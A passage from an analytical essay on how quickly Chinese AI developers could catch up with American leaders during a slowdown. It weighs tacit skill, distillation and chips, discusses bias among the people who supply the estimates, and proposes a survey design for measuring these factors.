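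Tacit skill can be homegrown, as when an engineer learns to manage large training runs at DeepSeek, or US-derived, as when an engineer learns at Google and then moves to Beijing. Some cases are hard to classify, such as a Chinese team that practices on smuggled Nvidia chips, because the skill is Chinese but the equipment is American.

The effects of a slowdown depend less on where a capability came from than on whether it would keep growing. Distillation would add less and less once the leader's models stopped improving. Smuggled chips could keep arriving whether or not American companies were training new models. An engineer who has returned from California keeps the skill and can teach it to colleagues, so after a year or two it works much like skill the company developed itself. Either kind of skill would help a follower keep improving after it had nothing left to copy. But returning engineers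 would stop bringing experience of the newest and largest American training runs if those runs stopped.

A slowdown would also test Gan's figures. If American developers paused and Chinese ones caught up after eight months, that would suggest their own research was stronger than the 81% diffusion share implies. But more chips or heavier use of Chinese models' own outputs could produce the same result, so it would still be hard to tell how much of that strength was tacit skill.

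### How far to trust these judgements

Many of the people who supply these estimates have a stake in the answer. The AI Futures Project wants the US to slow AI development for safety reasons, and a long Chinese catch-up time makes a slowdown look less dangerous. Parrack also argues for a slower pace. Employees who own shares in an AI company have a reason to believe that its know-how is hard to copy, while safety researchers who chose to work outside the companies may prefer to think they aren't missing much. Asking only one of these groups could shift the average estimate by months, though these interests don't make the estimates wrong.

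Insiders have also misjudged their rivals. Buck and Anders recall that DeepSeek V3 was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies. Someone who knows a leading company's methods in detail may have little idea what a competent team elsewhere can work out alone, or dismiss outside research because the company already has its own approach. Nobody has checked how earlier estimates of this kind turned out.

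A better survey would begin with people who have recently worked for both a leader and a follower, because they have watched different teams attempt similar work. It would name one follower and one fixed test, and ask how many months sooner the follower would reach the leader's present score if it received each of the following:

- ten times as many chips
- all the leader's documents and code, but none of its people
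- 20 engineers with experience of the leader's largest runs, who may not reveal its secrets
- 20 equally able researchers who have never worked on a large run
- both the extra chips and the experienced engineers

If respondents thought the experienced engineers would save five months and the equally able newcomers two, they would value experience at three months. The answers about chips and engineers together would show whether respondents think skill is worth more to a company with plenty of compute. Respondents should give a range for each answer and disclose any shares they own. The organisers should publish only combined results, since many employees can't legally discuss their work.

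The survey's organisers could also ask each respondent to forecast when the follower will match a current model, then give more weight to those whose forecasts turn out well. To test how long secrets last, they could ask respondents to privately list ten important methods their company hasn't published, then report six months later how many have become public, without naming them. If the usual answer was five, half of a leader's secrets would be out within six months, and secrecy would poorly explain a gap of several years.

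If individual answers had a standard deviation of four months, the average of 64 answers would have a standard error of half a month. This assumes that respondents' errors are independent. Many AI researchers in San Francisco know one another and hear the same rumours, so their answers could agree closely and all be wrong in the same direction. Including engineers in Beijing and Hangzhou, some of whom have never worked for an American company, would make a shared error easier to notice.
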